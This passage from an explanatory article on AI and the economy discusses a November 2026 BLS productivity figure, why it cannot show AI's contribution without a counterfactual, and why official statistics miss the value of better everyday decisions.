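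There is no sign yet of explosive growth in US productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and below the roughly 3% a year that the economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives for the computer boom around 2000 (Taipei Times, 2026).

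We can't tell from this figure which column of the forecast is nearer the truth, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If it would have grown by 1.5%, AI contributed 0.6 points, less than either column. If it would have grown by 1%, AI contributed 1.1 points, which is between the two. A single year's growth also depends on the business cycle, since companies get more out of the same staff when demand is strong. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect. A ten-year gain also may not be spread evenly over the decade, especially if companies take years to reorganise around a new tool.

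Most of the benefit of better everyday decisions would be missing from the figure in any case. Statisticians value a restaurant meal at its price, whether or not it suited the person who ate it. They don't count the evening a family saves by planning a holiday in ten minutes, because nobody was at work. If a borrower avoids the home-loan mistake and keeps the $4,000, output per hour hardly changes.
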